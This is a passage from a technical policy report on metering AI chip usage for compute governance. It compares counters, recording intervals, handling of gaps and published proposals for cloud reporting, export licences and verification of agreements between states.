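Some designs keep part of the detail without a full record over time.

**A histogram** counts how many hours the chip spent at each level of utilisation, without recording when. The training chip would show 2,136 hours at about 40%, and the serving chip 17,088 hours at about 5%. A histogram with ten levels would need only ten numbers per chip, and nobody could reconstruct the customer's schedule from them.

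Because the histogram has no dates, a chip that ran at 40% for three hours a day over the same 712 days would also show 2,136 hours at 40%, like the training chip. Building the histogram from daily averages would separate the two, because the part-time chip averages 5% a day. But no histogram can show whether thousands of chips were busy at the same time or at different times.

**A peak-window total** records the most work the chip did in any period of a fixed length, such as 30 consecutive days. The training chip would show about 10^21 operations, eight times as many as the serving chip. Moving the window forward a day at a time also avoids splitting a run between two bins. The chip has to store 30 daily totals to calculate the peak, but it can release only the peak.

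Peak totals are especially good at clearing an operator of suspicion, because a cluster's true peak can't exceed the sum of its chips' separate peaks. With a 90-day window, the serving cluster's peaks add up to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so it can't have completed a 10^26-operation run in any 90 days. The verifier learns less from a high sum, because the chips may have peaked at different times. The register should also restart at each inspection. Otherwise, it could hold the peak from one busy month for the rest of the chip's life.

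**Keeping fine data on the chip** lets the verifier see detail only when it has a reason to ask. France's electricity meters work in a similar way. The country's data-protection regulator, CNIL, warned in its *Délibération n° 2012-404 du 15 novembre 2012* (2012) that readings every ten minutes can reveal when people get up, go to bed and leave home. It recommended a technical block on shorter intervals, and said grid operators should collect detailed readings for managing the network only after detecting a supply problem.

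Under the current rules of Enedis (2025), the main French grid operator, the meter stores the detailed record unless the customer objects. Enedis collects it centrally only with the customer's consent or for certain tasks set out in law. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the meter sends out daily totals by default because billing depends on them.

An AI chip could similarly report daily totals and store its one-second readings, which would take up about 550 MB per chip for the reference run. Each day it would also send the verifier a hash of the stored data, so the verifier could detect any later changes. The verifier could then ask for the readings from a few randomly chosen hours. An hour is more than enough to identify the type of work, since Rahman and Tajdari found their classifier almost as accurate on five-second windows as on 30-second ones.

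Suppose an operator hides training in 5% of the cluster's chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. The chance that 100 randomly chosen chip-hours include none of it is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

The verifier would see only about 3 million of the 2.3 trillion values. It would still need a classifier that recognises disguised training, and it would have to treat a refusal to release the data as a failed check.

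Stored data remains a privacy risk even if nobody asks for it. CNIL pointed out that French data-protection law applies as soon as a meter collects personal data, whether or not it sends the data anywhere. It recommended keeping detailed readings only as long as necessary. A chip could erase its traces once the verifier has checked the period they cover.

### Overflow, resets and drifting clocks

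A counter that fills up and restarts from zero can still give a correct total if the verifier reads it often enough. A 64-bit counter of bytes moved to and from memory takes at least 64 days to fill. With monthly readings, a number lower than the last one means the counter has restarted once, and the verifier can add the missing 2^64 bytes. With readings every 90 days, the verifier can't always tell how many times the counter restarted. If readings are that far apart, the counter needs more bits, or should stop at its maximum and raise a flag.

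A power failure or a firmware update can also reset a counter. The chip should therefore save its total regularly to memory that keeps its contents without power. If it saves once an hour, a restart erases the record of at most an hour of work, or 0.05% of the reference run. Daily restarts could erase up to 4%. With a separate counter of restarts that nobody can set back, the verifier would know how many such losses to expect. Without it, the verifier couldn't tell whether a low lifetime total came from a new chip or from an old one whose total had been reset.

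Clock errors can put work in the wrong bin, but they don't change the total. A chip's clock that drifts by up to 20 parts per million would be wrong by at most about two and a half minutes after 89 days, which is negligible for daily bins and tolerable for hourly ones.

One-second traces need much better timing if the verifier wants to check whether chips ran their steps in sync. Two clocks drifting in opposite directions would be half a step apart after about 13 hours, so the verifier would have to correct them about twice a day. The verifier should do this with its own signed time signal, because an owner who could set the clock could also choose which period the work appeared in.

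### What a gap should mean

Gaps are common in the records of any large set of meters. Radovanovic and colleagues started with 1,589 households and lost almost a quarter of them to disruptions, breakdowns and meter replacements. Researchers can leave out incomplete data. Petralia and colleagues filled gaps of less than an hour by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, and discarded records with longer gaps.

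A verifier can do neither, because hidden work could have taken place during the gap. If every chip in the reference cluster had a one-hour gap each day, the missing hours could contain up to

32,768 × (1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s) × 3,600 s × 89 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

at the FP8 peak. That is twice the European threshold. One missing hour on one chip could hide only about 7 × 10^18 operations, which hardly matters.

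The chip can make most gaps harmless by storing its running total at the end of each bin, instead of the amount added during that bin. If ten daily entries go missing, the next one still includes the work from those days, and the verifier loses only the timing. NVIDIA's existing tensor-activity counter instead reports an average over at most 30 seconds, so Pedersen and colleagues advise collecting it at least that often. Software has to add up the readings, and a later reading can't make up for a missed one.

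With running totals and a count of restarts, the verifier can distinguish the main causes of a gap.

| Cause of the gap | Next running total | How to treat the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The read path failed but the chip kept counting | Higher by the work done | Accept the total, but treat its timing as unknown |
| The chip had no power | Unchanged, with one more restart | Count no work, if an outside power meter agrees |
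| The counter lost its value | Lower than before | Assume peak throughput since the last trusted reading, and investigate |

An outside power meter can often narrow down the last case. During a four-hour gap, a server of eight H100s would use about 7 kWh if idle and 31 kWh if training.

Kimpson compares an alarm from a current probe to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The verifier should treat a gap in the record the same way. Scattered gaps on a few chips are probably faults, while a simultaneous gap on thousands of chips needs an explanation that the verifier can check, such as a power cut. An idle chip should still send a signed reading for every bin, so the verifier can tell an idle chip from a broken meter.

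## Choosing a set of counters for three uses

Several published proposals already name a quantity to count. They choose different units because they want the count for different purposes.

### What current proposals count

RAND proposed in 2024 to adapt the performance counters that chips like the H100 already have. As Ansari describes it, extra logic would compare each counter with a maximum set by a licence. This is meant to restrict a chip that has no current licence. The main objection is that an owner can tamper with these counters. RAND's answer is to check several counters against one another, but this fails if one piece of altered firmware reports them all. Ansari would use adapted counters mainly for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

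Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, chose the clock cycle as the only unit. A licence permits a set number of cycles on one chip, and the chip stops when it has used them up. Every AI chip can count cycles, and cycles correspond closely to running time, which is easy to write into a rule.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with every valid licence and falls by one with every operation the block authorises. The block controls an essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops it when the allowance runs out. The allowance counts the block's own small operations, so the chip's maker would have to work out how many FLOP each one represents.

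Both designs are meant to make stolen, smuggled or unlicensed chips useless. An owner could try to defeat them by altering the hardware. Petrie replies that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100, and that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them.

Petrie and Aarne want to count every operation that could have contributed to a particular model. Each chip keeps a log with a separate entry for each chip's operation count, and sends the log along with any data. The receiving chip adds new entries to its own log and keeps the higher figure for any chip already listed. Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A's log then lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. With a single running total, A would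 add the 3,000 it received from B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

For the reference run, the log would have 32,768 entries of about 28 bytes, or 0.9 MB. Each message that carries gradients around the ring is about 30 MB, so attaching the log to every message would add about 3% to that traffic.

The main objection to these receipts is that an operator could take half-trained weights out of the system and bring them back disguised as new data, with no log attached. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect or delay incoming data. With a cap of 10^26 operations per round and a three-month delay each time, reaching 10^27 would take ten rounds and at least 30 months. They also note that the log may miss work whose results never leave the chip, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning to train on. That omission could be large in reinforcement learning.

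Dean and Larsen count chip-hours by type of work because they aim to slow AI progress as a whole, not to measure one run. They suggest that each company publish the split, including idle time, every two weeks. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from those it says don't advance capabilities. In their illustration, research on capabilities falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Lifland argues that delaying only training runs would let better algorithms pile up unused, so progress could jump when the runs went ahead.

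The main weakness is hidden chips, so Lifland would have auditors verify which chips the company has as well as how it uses them. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* also argues that peak speeds are a poor basis for converting to a common unit, because they are theoretical ceilings and become harder to compare as chip designs diverge. Publishing the conversion ratios, as Dean and Larsen propose, would let others redo the calculation but wouldn't make peak speed a better measure of work.

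In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting capability, measured by perplexity (how well a model predicts text), instead of compute (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

### The candidates against the three tests

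In this table, M marks an entry that rests mainly on measurement, and A one that rests mainly on calculation or argument.

| Candidate | Does it follow training scale? | Is it hard for an owner to falsify? | Does one total reveal little about customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Poorly: a software fault multiplied it by 2.5 (M) | Yes: the verifier can count chips and watch their power (A) | Partly: it shows spending (A) |
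| Tensor-active cycles | Well, within one number format (M) | No, though time and energy limit a false figure (A) | No: it is close to an operation count (A) |
| Operations | Best, apart from padding and recomputation (M) | No, with today's counters (A) | No: it shows business volume (A) |
| Memory occupancy | Poorly: sharding cut it by 40% without slowing training (M) | No, though a timing test can detect displaced data (M) | Yes, on its own (A) |
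| Memory traffic | Poorly: it depends on batch size, caches and software (A) | No: honest values vary too widely (A) | Yes, on its own (A) |
| Bytes between chips | Poorly: ordinary settings can change gradient traffic eightfold (A) | Partly: network taps miss traffic inside a server (A) | Yes, but not alongside an operation count (A) |
| Energy | Roughly: energy per operation varied 25-fold on one chip (M) | Yes, with a sealed outside meter (A) | Partly: it gives a rough idea of volume (A) |

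Most of the measurements concern training scale. The entries on falsification are nearly all arguments rather than measurements, because nobody has built a secure meter for an attacker to test. Researchers have measured privacy leaks from repeated readings, but not from single totals.

No candidate passes all three tests, so the best combination depends on who runs the chip and what the verifier needs to know.

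| | Cloud company reporting large runs | Chip sold under a usage limit | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main counter | Tensor-active cycles | Clock cycles on existing chips, operations on new ones | Operations, with subtotals by format |
| Supporting counters | Billed chip-hours | A second clock, active cycles, energy | Active cycles, memory traffic, energy measured outside the chip |
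| Recording interval | Daily totals for each customer | None: the chip stores only its remaining allowance | Daily running totals, with one-second readings kept on the chip |
| Read path | The cloud company's own software | Licences go in, and only proof of their use comes out | A guarantee processor and the verifier's own meter |

### A cloud company reporting large runs

An honest cloud company can trust its own readings, so the existing count of tensor-active cycles is the best main counter. Reading it adds almost no overhead, and it leaves out time the chip spends waiting. The company should assume the fastest training format that the chip supports, in case a tenant switches to it. Billed chip-hours are a good supporting counter because they exist for every make of chip and would reveal missing readings.

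The regulator needs only a running total for each customer, and the company can keep daily totals in case of a dispute. The running total shouldn't restart each year, because later fine-tuning can count towards the original run. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours, without looking at data or code, and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. The same system would work with active cycles instead of chip-hours.

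For the reference run, the cloud company would see 70 million chip-hours and 5.6 × 10^15 active cycles per chip. If it assumed FP8, it would calculate a ceiling of 2 × 10^26 operations. The ceiling would pass the American threshold after about 45 days, halfway through the run.

The final reading could correspond to anything from 0.67 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 model operations. The low figure applies if the chips used BF16 and executed 1.5 operations for every model operation, and the high figure applies if they used FP8 without padding or recomputation. If the customer let the company profile a few training steps, the range should narrow to a few per cent, as long as the settings stayed the same throughout the run.

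This meter would miss a run that the customer split among several cloud companies. With three equal parts, each company would calculate a ceiling of 6.7 × 10^25 and none would report it. The regulator could lower the reporting threshold to 10^25 and add up the reports by customer. A developer would then need at least 20 cloud companies to stay unnoticed. But the lower threshold would also catch ordinary services. The reference cluster would reach it after about five weeks of serving customers at 5% utilisation, so the reports would need to include the declared purpose. They wouldn't cover work on a developer's own chips.

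### A chip sold under a usage limit

A government might allow the export of a chip on condition that the buyer uses it only up to a limit. The regulator may never see the chip again, so the chip has to enforce the limit itself.

On existing chips, clock cycles are the safest main counter because the count doesn't depend on the number format or on which arithmetic unit does the work. The chip can compare two of its clocks and also check active cycles and energy. Petrie would have the chip discard the rest of its licence if such a check failed. None of these readings has to leave the chip, so this use reveals the least about customers.

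The designer must also choose how long each licence lasts. Petrie's example licence permits 10^15 cycles, which an H100 would use in about six days at the top speed of its tensor cores. Short licences let the regulator stop a chip quickly. But the chip must permanently record each used licence to prevent reuse, and Petrie expects it to have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. Five years of continuous use would take about 290 six-day licences, or 60 monthly ones. Before issuing more licences, the regulator should ask for signed proof that the chip has used the earlier ones, so that the owner can't stockpile them.

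The most that an H100 could do with one of these licences, in FP8, is

10^15 × 132 × 8,192 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 operations

so a run of 10^26 operations would need at least 92,000 licences. The regulator should therefore limit the total number issued to each buyer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that operators might get around operation caps by splitting a task, and a separate limit for each chip would invite exactly that, since a buyer with twice as many chips could do twice as much.

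In the reference run, each chip would need about 15 licences. The regulator would see only requests for 490,000 licences in total, which is consistent with anything from no training to a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. To be sure of preventing a run of 10^26 operations, it would have to stop issuing licences after 92,000. The reference run would then halt after 18 days, with only 2 × 10^25 model operations completed.

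Licences measured in clock cycles penalise honest buyers because an idle chip uses up its licence as fast as a busy one. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip also loses the rest of its licence when it powers off. New chips should count operations instead. An allowance of 10^26 executed operations would stop a run after 0.67 × 10^26 to 10^26 model operations, depending on padding and recomputation.

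Even a perfect limit wouldn't show what the buyer did with its allowance. The regulator would miss smaller training runs, fine-tuning of models trained by others, buyers who secretly pooled their licensed chips, and chips whose owners had broken the mechanism. The US think tank CNAS (2024) proposed a security module that would block any chip without up-to-date firmware and a current licence. It suggested less secure hardware could be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the chips.

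### An agreement between rivals

In an agreement between states, the owner controls the machine and may have the resources of a government. The main counter should count operations, with a subtotal for each format, because the verifier has to match the reading to declared work.

A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure should collect this count and compare it with active cycles and memory traffic, without disclosing the ratios. Petrie and colleagues suggest that such processors could combine their records and certify that training a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without disclosing the exact number. The verifier also needs a sealed electricity meter on each server, so that at least one reading doesn't pass through the chip. Daily totals are enough to find large runs, and the one-second readings can stay on the chip for spot checks.

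The counters still can't tie the operations to a particular model. Petrie and Aarne's receipts would do this, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes another way. The chip's firmware occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a record of the training data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that repeating the recorded training would produce the saved weights.

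The sample can be small. If the reference run used 32,768 of a country's one million chips, and each of those 32,768 had saved a copy, a random sample of 140 chips would have a 99% chance of including at least one that held a copy. The inspectors would still need the record to find out how large the run was.

With a working guarantee processor, the verifier would see at least 10^26 executed operations for the reference run, and more if the developer recomputed or padded. If the reading were 1.33 × 10^26, the model operations could be between 0.89 × 10^26 and 1.33 × 10^26. Re-running a few steps on a secure machine should narrow this range to a few per cent, as in the cloud case.

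The range would be wider if the owner had broken into the enclosure and falsified every reading from the chip. By the earlier calculation with A100 figures, an energy check would detect only counts below about 69% of the true one. The true count behind a reported 10^26 could then be as much as 1.45 × 10^26, and probably more, because a server's meter also includes the energy used by fans and processors.

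No guarantee processor is ready, so an agreement signed now would have to rely on chip-hours, sealed meters and current probes. For the reference run, the verifier would see 70 million chip-hours and 67 GWh. Probes might show that the chips were training, but the verifier could conclude only that the run used at most 5 × 10^26 operations.

Neither version would detect chips missing from the inventory. A hidden site with a tenth as many H100s as the reference cluster could perform up to 5 × 10^25 operations in the same 89 days. Shavit acknowledges that older chips that governments can't locate or modify set a minimum size for the runs such a system can detect.

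### What firmware can do and what needs new chips

The cloud meter needs no change to NVIDIA's chips, only software to add up the readings. A cloud company could start with its billing records, which Ansari rates as ready to use today.

A usage limit based on clock cycles could run on chips already sold, if they have secure boot and rollback protection, as the H100 appears to. Petrie estimated that a first version of the firmware would take about three months and a more robust version about six. The firmware would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because it wouldn't have to recognise different kinds of work. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent. O'Gara and colleagues describe it as a system of paid licences that unlock features on certain chips.

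Owners of existing chips would have little reason to install the new firmware, so Petrie suggests making installation a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. The security blocks and a fixed counter of operations would need new hardware.

For an agreement between rivals, the verifier can attach electricity meters and current probes to existing servers. But saving copies of the weights requires new firmware, and Shavit warns that many chips already sold lack the security features to support it.

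The guarantee processor could be added to existing hardware or built into a new chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that plugs into a spare PCIe slot and reads the AI chip's memory directly. It would be fairly easy to install, but a sophisticated owner might feed it false data. Another version would replace the network card. All traffic between servers would then pass through it, so it could attach the receipts, but data that chips exchange over NVLink would bypass it.

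Building the processor into the AI chip would be the most secure option but also the slowest. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne set a goal of having guarantee processors ready for large-scale use by 2027. A year later, Ansari cited an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.
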